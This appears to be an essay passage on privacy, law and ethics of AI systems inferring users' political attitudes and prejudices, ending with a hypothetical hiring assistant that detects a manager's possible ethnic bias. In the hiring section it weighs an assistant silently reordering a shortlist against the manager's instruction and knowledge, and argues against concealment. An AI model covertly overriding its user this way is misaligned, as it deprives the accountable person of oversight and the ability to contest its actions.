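In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, so many inferences would have lost its protection. The Commission dropped that change from the final proposal. According to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025), Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was "quite relieved".

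The proposal still contains a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that the exception would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data, because companies could leave such data in a system when removing them would take disproportionate effort. The Commission designed the exception for sensitive data that remain in a system despite efforts to keep them out, so it would be a poor justification for deliberately labeling users by their politics.

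On October 21, 2026, member state governments in the Council of the EU agreed on a negotiating position that adds safeguards to the exception and keeps the current definition of personal data. By late November, the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, so negotiations had not begun and the existing GDPR still applied.

The privacy group noyb objects to a different part of the text, which would presume that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, says this could let companies personalize advertising without consent if they use AI to do it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. A legitimate interest does not override Article 9, so companies would still need an exception for political opinions. But if Schrems is right, an inferred prejudice that falls outside Article 9 would lose protection.

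### Why the AI Act mostly leaves text alone

The EU's AI Act restricts some systems that infer emotions or categorize people, but these rules mainly concern biometric data, such as measurements of faces, voices and movements. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use a person's biometric data to deduce their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover systems that infer the same things from chat messages.

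The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interprets the ban as applying only to inferences from biometric data. Under that reading, the ban covers a program that infers an employee's anger from the rhythm of her typing, but not one that infers it from her words.

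The distinction could matter for Meta AI because it accepts speech. The ban would apply to a system that judged a user's politics from the sound of her voice, but not to one that transcribed her speech and analyzed only the words. An attitude toward a person or group is not obviously an emotion, so the rules on emotion recognition might not cover an inferred prejudice either.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone's preferences, predispositions, attitudes or other traits. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the state's Attorney General, concludes that consumers have a right to see such inferences even if the business made them internally. One of its examples is the label "likely voter".

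According to WilmerHale (2022), the opinion sets two conditions. The inference must come from personal information, and the business must use it to create a profile of the consumer. IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022) notes that a business that wants to withhold an inference as a trade secret must prove its claim. Courts give the Attorney General's opinions considerable weight but don't have to follow them.

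A Californian who sees an inferred label may still have trouble removing it. The right to delete covers information that a business collects from the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced the inference itself. Since 2023, consumers have also had a right to correct inaccurate information. Under the state's regulations, businesses must consider all the circumstances, including whether the information is subjective and what documents support it. The consumer's word may be enough if the business has no documents and was not the source of the information, but the business usually is the source of an inferred attitude.

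The 2023 changes also let people limit how businesses use sensitive information to infer things about them. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions, so "averse to side B" would get less protection there than in Europe. Newer regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, with the main duties starting in 2027. They cover decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans, and specifically exclude advertising.

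In California, the reader could therefore probably find out that a company considers her averse to side B. In Europe, she could also stop the company from using that label for direct marketing without proving it wrong.

### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that European law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. The paper calls inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct and object to them than they have for data they supply themselves. It proposes a new right for high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are important for decisions.

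Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for it,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision,
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that she considers unreasonable.

To justify the label "averse to side B", the company would first have to defend using a letter that the reader polished for her mother, and then explain why her politics should affect the ads she sees. The third requirement would also be difficult to meet, because even a fairly accurate program can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few users hold the attitude. For an inferred prejudice, the company might have no good standard for measuring accuracy.

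The proposal would help most in the cases where correction works worst, because the company would have to justify the inference in advance rather than leave the reader to disprove a prejudice she can't observe. A company that couldn't justify it would have to leave the label out.

One objection to a new right is that existing law already provides much of the same protection. If Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius are right that the accuracy rule covers opinions, regulators could already demand evidence for an inferred attitude. The Court's later rulings on indirect sensitive data and explanations have also narrowed the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt described in 2019. But those rulings help less with inferences about prejudice, which may fall outside Article 9, or with ads too minor to trigger a right to an explanation.

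Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) raises a broader problem for individual rights. Because programs learn from many people's data, no one can control what companies infer about them by managing only their own data. A duty to justify the method would address part of this problem, because it would apply to the company whether or not anyone complained.

The proposed right could also be too narrow for advertising. Choosing which of two pairs of boots to advertise is hardly an important decision, even if the system relies on a guess about the buyer's politics. The same guess could have much greater consequences if a company used it to choose which political ads she saw, or if an employer bought it. Regulators would have to consider what a company does with a label over time, because a company that stores "averse to side B" to sell boots can later use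 it for something else.

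## The privacy argument: whether inference without consent wrongs the user

An inference can be legal and still wrong the person it concerns. Philosophers disagree about whether this happens when a company works out what someone thinks from things she chose to reveal. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim to control who has access to what is in their minds, including their attitudes.
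2. A system can gain that access by inferring attitudes from what people disclose.
3. Someone who freely discloses information does not thereby give up her claim over everything that a system can infer from it.
4. Therefore, inferring her attitudes without her consent can infringe her claim, even if she freely gave every input.

Infringing a claim means acting against it, which is sometimes justified. For example, a detective may have good reason to look into a suspect's private life.

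The second premise holds better for some attitudes than for others. Programs can infer party preference from posts fairly well, but nobody has shown that they can infer an individual's implicit attitudes from free text. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about the third premise.

### Can people give up a right by accident?

Rumbold and Wilson (2018) give the main defense of the third premise in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. They begin with Radar, a web application that the charity Samaritans launched in 2014 to help prevent suicide. Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and alerted the subscriber to signs of distress. Samaritans didn't tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. It said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. After an outcry, Samaritans permanently took Radar offline nine days after the launch.

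Rumbold and Wilson trace this reasoning to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She argued in 1975 that if you leave a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it, you have waived your right that he not look, even if you left it there by accident. Thomson didn't discuss inference, but her logic suggests that you have also waived your right over anything he can infer from it.

Rumbold and Wilson reply that waiving a right is an intentional act. If you give a neighbor your garden key so he can water the flowers, he can also get to your swimming pool, but you haven't given him permission to swim.

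In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, a famous actress named Annabel keeps a rare genetic disorder secret. To promote medical research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, unaware that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. A researcher detects it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he violates her right to privacy, although she published the DNA deliberately.

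Annabel knows about her disorder, whereas the news reader may not know that she is averse to side B. The reader may still have a privacy claim, because the researcher would have wronged Annabel at least as much if she had first learned of her disorder from the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson's rule can cover this case, since it depends on whether there is reason to think that the person would have wanted to keep the information private.

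Another limit on the right is a bigger problem for implicit attitudes. Rumbold and Wilson say the right covers facts about a person's history and actions, but not other people's judgments of her character, such as whether she is wise or morally upstanding. The reader's support for a party is a fact that she can share with some people and not others, but calling her "prejudiced" is partly a moral judgment. A company could therefore claim that it is only judging her by her conduct, as anyone may. However, Rumbold and Wilson defend judgments based on what people say and do in public, and what she clicks on in a news app isn't public.

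### Whether the information fits the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reaches a similar conclusion without asking what the user meant to waive. She argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that gathering and sharing information must fit the norms of the setting. Zimmer (2005) notes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that it is appropriate to discuss your physical condition in a medical setting, but not your salary. The norms also govern where information goes next. According to Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many people would accept their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but object if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

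Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five features that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Take the letter about side B's housing plan that the reader had a chatbot polish for her mother, and suppose the company later passes the label "averse to side B" to its advertising system:

| | Help with the letter | Use of the label |
|---|---|---|
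| Subject | Her mother | The reader |
| Sender | The reader | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | The chatbot | The advertising system |
| Type of information | Opinion on a housing plan | General political attitude |
| Terms of the transfer | To improve the wording | To choose ads |

All five features differ, so her willingness to share the letter is no reason to think the second flow is acceptable. But not every inference is wrong under this theory. If the chatbot infers from her edits that she likes short sentences, and it writes shorter ones in the next draft, the information stays in the setting where she provided it.

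Chatbots are too new to have settled norms, and companies can influence the norms that develop. If every chatbot profiled its users' politics, people might come to expect it without finding it acceptable. The norms therefore need a basis other than common practice, such as the purpose of the service. People use a news app to stay informed, and a hidden record of their prejudices does little to help with that.

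### If every step is legitimate

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) rejects the third premise. According to his Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one of Mainz's examples, Jones keeps boring his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, with details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and correctly infers that Jones does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics private and had no idea that his truck could reveal them. But he chose to talk about the truck, and the data were public. Mainz argues that if every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how the result could violate Jones's rights. He compares this to Robert Nozick's view that a distribution of goods is just if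 it arose from a just distribution through just steps.

Innocent steps can add up to something objectionable. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that collected a person's online photos, extracted the locations stored in them and plotted the locations on a map, which could reveal where the person lived and worked. Mainz could reply that the wrong lies in what a stalker does with the map, but many people would object to a stranger mapping their movements even if he never used the map.

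Mainz also allows an exception that could cover much commercial profiling. If someone asks for information because he knows what he can infer from it, and knows that the other person doesn't realize this and would mind, he may have obtained the information by deception, in which case the Inference Principle doesn't apply. A company that records clicks to infer attitudes, knowing that its users don't expect this, may be in the same position. Users are unlikely to expect such inferences, since people are poor at judging what a model can infer from text.

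Mainz mainly objects that Rumbold and Wilson's view demands too much. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right to privacy if he deliberately worked out her disorder from stories she told at a party. But they excuse inferences that people can't help making, such as realizing from a friend's bad coq au vin that he didn't spend the summer training as a chef. Mainz argues that, on their view, if Tim knew in advance that he couldn't stop himself from inferring Jones's politics, he would have some obligation to look away when Jones drives home, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about the truck.

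This objection is much weaker against a company, which can choose not to run a program that estimates its users' politics. Chatbots are a partial exception, because models can infer a user's group without anyone asking them to. A developer may be unable to prevent these inferences but can still avoid storing them in a profile.

### Thinking about someone

Nobody has a right not to be thought about. Thomson held that looking or listening can violate someone's right to privacy, but merely knowing something about them can't. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* goes further and denies that we have a right against others acquiring information about us, because acquiring information is a change in someone's internal state, not an action. On this view, we can have rights only against how people acquire information and what they do with it.

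This objection is a good reason to read the first premise as a claim against certain ways of finding out what is in someone's mind. The objection doesn't protect the company, because running a program on three months of clicks is a way of acquiring information, and choosing ads based on the result is a way of using it. Mainz accepts that Tim's computer made the inference and still sees no violation, so the dispute again depends on whether Jones gave up his claim by talking about his truck.

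### What friends and therapists do

People constantly infer each other's attitudes. A friend may notice that the reader rolls her eyes whenever side B comes up, and a therapist may realize that a client resents his father. If these inferences are acceptable, critics of profiling need to explain why it is different when a company makes them.

One difference is scale. Mainz says that the number of people Facebook makes inferences about doesn't matter in principle, and he seems right that numbers alone don't wrong any one user. But scale removes a practical protection, because a friend has limited time and attention, while a program can check every user for attitudes that nobody had any reason to suspect.

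An inference's commercial purpose, or lack of one, doesn't determine whether it wrongs someone. Radar was a charity's attempt to save lives, and people still objected to it. A bookseller who guesses a customer's politics and recommends a novel is trying to make money but probably does her no wrong. Purpose matters more when we ask whether an infringement is justified. Rumbold and Wilson think it may be acceptable to tell your family that your sister has lost her job, so that they can support her. Selling boots is a much weaker reason to share what you have inferred about someone.

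Storage makes a bigger difference, because a friend's impression changes as she sees more of the reader, while a label can remain in a profile for years and the company can copy it into systems that make other decisions. This threatens an interest that Andrei Marmor, whose account Rumbold and Wilson adopt, thinks the right to privacy protects. It is people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others, including the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people.

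Profiling is also one-sided. The reader can ask what her friend is thinking and draw conclusions about the friend in return. A therapist reveals little about herself, but the client asked for her help, hears her interpretations and can dispute them. The reader can do none of this with a hidden profile, so it is harder to defend than a guess a chatbot makes during a conversation and then discards, even if both rely on the same words.

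### If the inference is false

On the epistemic account, a common theory of privacy, a person has privacy about a fact as long as nobody else knows or rationally believes it. If the reader isn't averse to side B, there is no aversion for anyone to know about, so the label doesn't reduce her privacy. Mainz finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could violate her right to privacy, and he defends only correct inferences.

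In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch accepts the epistemic account but argues that someone can violate your right to privacy without reducing your privacy. In one of his cases, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about Linda. In another, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house and never looks at the footage. Linda and Dough lose no privacy on this account, but Shoshana and Barrack seem to violate their right to privacy.

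Munch's explanation is that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry, meaning that someone wants the answer to a question and takes steps to get it. It doesn't matter whether they succeed. He considers two other explanations and rejects both:

- **Risk.** Björn Lundgren argues that the right also forbids putting someone's privacy at substantial risk. But Shoshana might be such a bad reasoner that there is almost no risk of her learning anything true.
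- **Position.** Carissa Véliz argues that people violate the right if they put themselves in a position to invade someone's privacy and intend to do so. This would count buying an X-ray device to spy on a neighbor as a violation, even if the buyer never used it.

On Munch's account, a company begins an inquiry when it runs a program on the reader's log to find out which side she dislikes, but not when it buys the program. A system that only predicts clicks might infer her politics even though no one set out to discover them. In a similar case from Marmor, Bob is playing with an X-ray machine and inadvertently violates Mary's right to privacy by pointing it at what he thinks is a bare wall in her house. Munch extends his account to such cases by including steps that could form part of an inquiry, and he compares these cases to negligent crimes.

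Not every inquiry violates someone's rights, and Munch doesn't claim that it does. Shoshana should never have opened the diary, so her case doesn't show that it's wrong to draw inferences from information someone gave freely. Mainz could agree that Shoshana violated Linda's right and still defend Tim. Munch gives a good reason to think that a false result doesn't excuse a wrongful inquiry, but we still need the third premise to show that the inquiry was wrongful.

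In earlier work that Mainz discusses, Munch argues that using statistics to infer private information can be just as objectionable as using an X-ray device to see it. Mainz responds that the inference is unobjectionable if the data used were obtained legitimately, but he doesn't attempt a full reply.

### Exposed or misrepresented

A true label may also reveal less than it seems to. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, argue that people lose privacy when someone perceives their personal matters or forms a warranted belief about them, meaning a belief supported by good enough evidence. In the earlier example, where the program was 80% accurate and 10% of users held the attitude, only 31% of flagged users held it. An employee who knew these figures would be warranted in believing only that a particular flagged user was three times as likely as average to hold the attitude,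 though the user might want to keep that private too.

Low accuracy therefore weakens the complaint about privacy. But it strengthens a separate complaint, which is that the system has misrepresented the user. The table shows how many people would be flagged among 1,000 users, 100 of whom hold the attitude:

| Accuracy for both groups | Flagged users who hold the attitude | Flagged users who don't |
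|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 360 |
| 80% | 80 | 180 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 97% | 97 | 27 |

Flagged users can object that the system exposes an attitude they hold or falsely attributes one to them. As accuracy improves, the system exposes more people and misrepresents fewer. The evidence that implicit attitudes can be inferred from text is weak, so misrepresentation is probably more common at present, unless the attitude is very widespread.

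A user may object that a label misrepresents her or that it reveals an attitude she wants to keep private. Correcting the label would help with the first complaint but make the second worse. She knows which complaint she has if the label concerns her party preference, because she can tell whether it is accurate, but she can't be sure if it concerns a prejudice she doesn't recognize in herself. She can still object to the inquiry itself, because that objection doesn't depend on the result.

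Even a user who has the automatic response might have grounds to complain that she has been misrepresented. A label such as "prejudiced" may imply that she endorses the attitude, when she would reject it if she knew she had it.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

According to Mainz, the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder hold that certain thoughts about a person can wrong that person, regardless of what caused the thoughts or what they cause. Suppose someone privately concludes that a friend is prejudiced against women, but never mentions it or treats her differently. If the friend found out, she might feel she was owed an apology just for the thought.

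Mainz calls this view controversial. He thinks that even racist thoughts violate nobody's rights unless someone acts on them. People also can't always choose what they believe. Munch adds that a belief is a state, and that we don't usually regard states as violating rights. Basu could still be right that beliefs wrong people, because some wrongs, perhaps including ingratitude, don't violate rights.

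It is doubtful whether a stored label such as "averse to side B" counts as a belief, since possibly nobody at the company has read it. Kevin Macnish argues that computers don't reduce privacy by storing and analyzing information, because they don't understand it. Munch and Mainz discuss this argument but are not sure he is right. Still, the label functions partly like a belief, since it affects how the system treats the reader. Munch also accepts that groups can inquire and know things, so a company might have beliefs that none of its employees has.

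The reader can object to the label without settling this. Her friend may not be able to help suspecting her, but the company chose to create the label and can delete it. Storing the label is also an action, so the objection that beliefs are only states doesn't apply. Basu's view would matter most for a label that nobody reads and no system uses. But such a label doesn't seem to wrong the reader, even if a friend's silent belief does, because nobody is thinking badly of her.

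In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) compares privacy violations to discrimination and argues that beliefs or knowledge about others can be wrongful because they rest on illicit reasons. A man might be wronged in a similar way if a program labels him prejudiced against women because of his age and religion, even if the label is correct.

### Consent to an unknown finding

A company could answer the argument against inference without consent by asking users for permission. But valid consent requires users to know what they are agreeing to, and nobody can tell them in advance which unrecognized attitudes a system will find. If this requirement included knowing the result, users could never consent to the inference.

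Requiring users to know the result of an inference before they can consent to it would be too strict. A patient can agree to a blood test without knowing the result, as long as she understands what the test is for, what it involves and who will see the result. Likewise, a user needs to understand what a system will try to infer about her, but not what it will conclude.

Psychological tests and therapy, as they usually work, meet this condition much better than general terms of service do:

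| | Psychological test | Therapy | General terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Set in advance | Develops with the client | Often just "personalization" |
| Material | Responses during the test | What the client says and does in sessions | Potentially everything the user writes or does |
| Findings | The person can usually learn them | Come up in conversation | Often stay hidden |
| Stopping | During the test | At any session | By changing settings, if possible, or leaving |

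Someone who takes the Implicit Association Test on race knows that she will learn something about her responses to race, even if the result surprises her. Therapy is a harder case because the client doesn't know which subjects will come up. But she can respond to each finding as it emerges, change the subject, or stop coming, so in effect she keeps renewing her consent as she learns more about what she agreed to.

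Users agree to terms of service once, at the start. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that making privacy policies clearer can't fix this, because the policies would still depend on people being able to understand every relevant fact when they agree. Cofone (2023), in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, says people accept such policies mechanically because they lack alternatives and don't know what the choice means.

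Mainz points out that on some theories, consent is an act of communication, so people can give it without intending to. He adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what users share online. But expecting a company to guess which shoes you like is different from expecting it to look for your prejudices. Someone who accepts a policy that mentions only "personalization" hasn't communicated consent to a search for her prejudices, whatever she intended.

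A developer could ask a more specific question: "May we check your comments from the past three months for signs that you treat men's and women's arguments differently? Only you would see the result, and it could be wrong." The user could understand this and refuse. She should also be able to decline to hear the result, just as some patients would rather not know about a genetic risk. If she does hear it, the developer should ask again before storing or using it, because she might want to learn about an attitude without wanting a system to act on it, and by then she would know what she was agreeing to.

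If a reader already knows she holds a political view, the company could ask her what it is instead of asking for permission to infer it.

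## A hiring assistant: acting on an attitude the user has not endorsed

An assistant that has found a pattern in a user's behavior can follow or ignore it when answering the user's next request. In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an assistant to shortlist ten applicants for a vacancy "on merit". The assistant has a log of her last round of hiring, in which she read 60 applications. She spent an average of 40 seconds per application on the 15 applicants from one ethnic group and 58 seconds on the other 45. She has never told the assistant what she thinks of the group.

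The assistant could follow the log and favor the kind of applicant she reads closely, or it could follow her instruction and ignore the log. It could correct for the bias without telling her, for example by moving the group's applicants up the list. Or it could tell her about the pattern and ask what she makes of it.

| | Effect on the manager | Effect on applicants | Her ability to object |
|---|---|---|---|
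| Follow the log | Her habit becomes a rule | The group loses places | None, unless she notices who is missing |
| Follow the instruction | She gets what she asked for but doesn't learn of the habit | The shortlist is fairer, but she may still skim it | She can dispute the criteria |
| Correct silently | She gets help she doesn't know about | The group gains, and others lose if the finding is wrong | None |
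| Tell her and ask | She learns of the pattern and may feel accused | The group gains if she acts on it | She can check, reject or accept the finding |

### What a shorter reading time could mean

The 18-second gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If her reading times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 36 seconds. The 15 applicants may also have sent shorter resumes, or she may have reached most of them at the end of the day.

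Even a real gap need not come from dislike. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, describe a decision maker who reads an application only when reading might change the decision. In a selective job market, the default is to reject, so reading pays off only if it turns up someone above the bar. If reading reveals an applicant's quality completely and quality follows a bell curve, the average gain from reading is

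φ(*d*) − *d*(1 − Φ(*d*))

where *d* is the distance between the group's average and the bar in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *d*, and Φ is the share of the curve below *d*. The same formula applies to a landlord who accepts most applicants and reads to find the few below the bar. The table compares two groups, one of which the decision maker expects to be half a standard deviation weaker.

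| | Gain from reading, stronger group | Gain from reading, weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, with the stronger group 1 standard deviation below the bar | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| Landlord, with the stronger group 1 standard deviation above the bar | 0.083 | 0.198 |

The same low opinion of a group makes employers read less about its members and landlords read more. Bartoš and colleagues found both patterns when they sent job and rental applications under invented names in the Czech Republic. Employers opened 63% of resumes with majority names and 47% of those with Asian-sounding names. Landlords opened the personal websites of 41% of minority applicants and 33% of majority applicants, but invited 49% of minority applicants to view the apartment, compared with 72% of majority applicants.

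Recruiters can also discriminate without reading any faster. *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) found that recruiters on a Swiss public job site contacted immigrant and minority jobseekers 4–19% less often than similar Swiss jobseekers, depending on the country of origin. It found no evidence that the recruiters spent less time on minority profiles. An assistant that tracked only reading time would have missed this discrimination, so the assistant should also check whether the manager invites equally qualified applicants at the same rate.

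The manager may therefore dislike the group, expect less of it, or treat it like any other. If she only expects less of it, cutting her reading short still discriminates against its members, because a strong applicant has less chance to prove her wrong.

### Following the log

The case for following the log is that choices show what people want. Almost any manager could easily write "on merit", but the log records how she spent her own time on 60 applications. If the assistant ignores what holds her attention, she may throw out its list and start again. She may also have a skill she can't put into words, as an experienced recruiter might spot a weak resume in seconds.

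But the log records attention, and people don't always pay attention to what serves their aims. *Racial Attention Deficit* (Levine, Reypens and Stark) reports experiments in which White Americans paid less attention to Black peers even when it was in their own interest to pay more. In any case, fast behavior is poor evidence of what someone wants on reflection. She also chose to write "on merit", and that was the only choice she made about this shortlist.

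If she is skilled at judging resumes, the assistant can look for that skill without copying her response to ethnicity, by comparing how she treats strong and weak resumes within each group. That skill would not explain why she spends less time on one group's resumes when they are as good as everyone else's.

Suppose, however, that the manager really does want to exclude the group. Revealed preference would then support following the log, but the applicants would still have a claim to fair treatment, and ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal in the United States and the European Union. A news feed that follows its reader's dislikes mostly affects the reader, but a shortlist determines whether other people get an interview.

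The harm to applicants from the group could be much larger than the user's habit suggests. Suppose 20 equally qualified applicants compete for ten places, and five of them belong to the group. A random draw would give the group 2.5 places on average. If the assistant ranks applicants by how interested it predicts she will be, and subtracts even a tiny amount from the scores of group members, the other 15 applicants will fill all ten places. Deleting the ethnicity field may not prevent this, because an assistant can learn to subtract for a school, a neighborhood or a turn of phrase instead. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even without data on who belongs to it.

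The manager would be unlikely to correct such a list. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview in each of several scenarios, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The manager might be more careful than participants who had four minutes per scenario to fill hypothetical jobs, because she will have to work with the new employee, but the list she reviews would already match her own habit.

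An early disadvantage can also continue after hiring. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes research in which managers with stronger implicit bias interacted less with minority workers, who then put in less effort, which seemed to confirm the managers' low expectations.

### Following the instruction

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of why some of a person's desires represent her and others don't. In a 1971 essay, he described an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to abstain. The addict wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he has but does not endorse.

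On this account, the manager may tend to pass over the group, but she wants to base her hiring decisions on merit. An assistant that follows her instruction acts on the desire she endorses.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, and it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the others. The manager's case has a further difficulty. The addict knows about his craving and rejects it, but she may never have noticed her habit. Her instruction commits her to a standard that the habit violates, but she has not rejected the habit itself. She might also have written "on merit" only because managers are supposed to.

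Another argument for following the instruction is that the assistant's only authority to choose whom the company interviews comes from the manager, and she authorized it to select on merit. This argument applies whichever desire is most truly hers. A human assistant who received the same instruction but selected the people he thought she secretly preferred would exceed his authority, even if he guessed correctly. This is true even if she wrote the instruction without much thought, because other people are entitled to rely on what she said.

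Even the manager can't authorize the assistant to discriminate by changing her instruction, because she acts for an employer with legal duties to applicants.

The instruction is hard to follow because the assistant has to decide what merit means. If it learns this from the people the user invited in the past, it will still be following the log. It should ask her which qualifications matter and apply the same criteria to everyone.

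The assistant may also be biased. To make their simulation realistic, Wilson and colleagues first measured how existing language models ranked resumes. For high-status jobs, recommendations based on the models' preferences favored White over Black candidates 83.5% of the time, averaged over two kinds of job. According to *BiasLab* (2026), New York City requires an independent, published bias audit before employers can use automated tools to make hiring decisions. An audit would address the tool's bias, but it would not show what the manager does with the shortlist.

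The main gap in this option is that it doesn't change how she reads about the applicants. Even with a fair list, she might spend 40 seconds reading about each of three applicants from the group and a minute on each of the others, then interview only the others.

### Correcting silently

The assistant could try to close that gap without telling her. It could put the group's applicants at the top, where she reads most carefully, or write longer summaries of their experience. This would serve her stated aim and protect the applicants without accusing her of anything. It might also work very well, since participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed recommendations that went against common stereotypes and recommendations that matched them.

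The usual objection is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices without her consent for her own good. The assistant acts paternalistically if it adjusts the list to spare the user an embarrassing mistake. If it does so to protect applicants, it is no more paternalistic than a colleague who stops her from throwing away an application, and a person's right to make her own mistakes doesn't extend to mistakes that harm other people.

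The assistant could be justified in intervening to protect applicants, but not in hiding the intervention from the manager. She is answerable for the shortlist, and a rejected applicant may ask her to explain it. She would say that she ranked people on merit, when in fact the assistant had moved some of them up. Because she wouldn't know about the change, she also couldn't point out that the 15 resumes in her log were short, or that she had already read some of them on paper.

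If the finding is wrong, the correction is unfair. Suppose the manager treats every group alike, but the assistant gives the group a small advantage because of a few seconds' difference in her reading times. In the example with 20 equally qualified applicants, all five members of the group would make the list, leaving five places for the other 15, whose chance of an interview would fall from one in two to one in three.

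The assistant could protect applicants from a manager's first impressions more simply, by hiding every applicant's name and photograph until she has chosen whom to interview and telling her that it does so. It would not need to infer anything about her. Hiding names and photographs is only a partial remedy, because resumes contain other clues to ethnicity and she will eventually meet the applicants. But a company can offer it to all managers, including those whose logs show nothing unusual.

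### Telling her and asking

If the assistant tells the manager what it found, she can check the finding against what she remembers, reject it, or accept it and change how she reads. The assistant can't do these things for her. If she accepts the finding, she will have judged the habit herself, and the assistant won't have to guess her view of it from the words "on merit".

There is some evidence that people act on such information. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) gave Italian teachers an Implicit Association Test about immigrants. In a field experiment in about 100 schools, half of the schools' teachers learned their scores shortly before end-of-semester grading and the other half shortly after. Teachers who knew their scores when grading gave immigrant students higher grades relative to native students.

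A second experiment tested whether telling teachers their own scores affected their grading. About 200 teachers received a general message about bias against immigrants, and half of them also learned their own scores. A few weeks later, they all graded ten tests that the researchers had randomly labeled with native- or immigrant-sounding names. On average, learning the score had no additional effect, but it did affect grading by teachers with strong negative stereotypes, who had not responded to the general message alone. This effect came from teachers who had not expected their result, which is consistent with their having been unaware of their bias.

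VoxEU's *Revealing implicit stereotypes*, a summary of the research, adds that only teachers who expressed no explicit views against immigrants responded. Telling the manager in this case may well help, because she says she wants to hire on merit. A manager who knew about her hostility and accepted it would probably carry on as before.

The experiments also give reason to worry about overcorrection. In a 2018 version of the paper, Alesina and colleagues reported that literature teachers' stereotypes were unrelated to how they graded immigrants, yet these teachers still raised immigrants' grades when they learned their own scores. A manager who had treated everyone fairly might likewise start favoring the group after a warning, which would be unfair to other applicants.

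Teachers had agreed to take a test, whereas the manager asked only for a shortlist. An unexpected remark about her prejudices could feel like an accusation, and could easily be false. Suppose an assistant makes five comparisons between ethnic groups for each of 1,000 managers who treat everybody alike, and flags any gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, it will flag about 226 of these managers.

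The philosopher Neil Levy writes in *Am I A Racist?* that calling someone even a little racist is "an accusation we should not level without good reason." An 18-second gap doesn't justify that accusation, but it does justify telling her that she spent 40 seconds on some applications and 58 on others, that the difference could be chance, and that she might want to look at them again. She can verify all of this, and it doesn't judge her character.

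If she says the pattern means nothing, the assistant should not treat her denial as proof of bias, for the reasons given in the discussion of chatbot profiles. It can still suggest that she read the shortlist with the names hidden, since that would do no harm if she is right.

She might also accept the finding and say that she would prefer not to interview people from that group. The assistant should then refuse to use ethnicity. It asked her whether the finding was accurate and what she wanted to do about how she reads applications, but she does not get to decide how the applicants deserve to be treated.

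### Whether the attitude belongs to her

Suppose the manager does have an automatic negative response to the group. Philosophers disagree about whether such a response is part of who she is. If it is, following the log might seem more faithful to her, and it might be fair to call her "biased".

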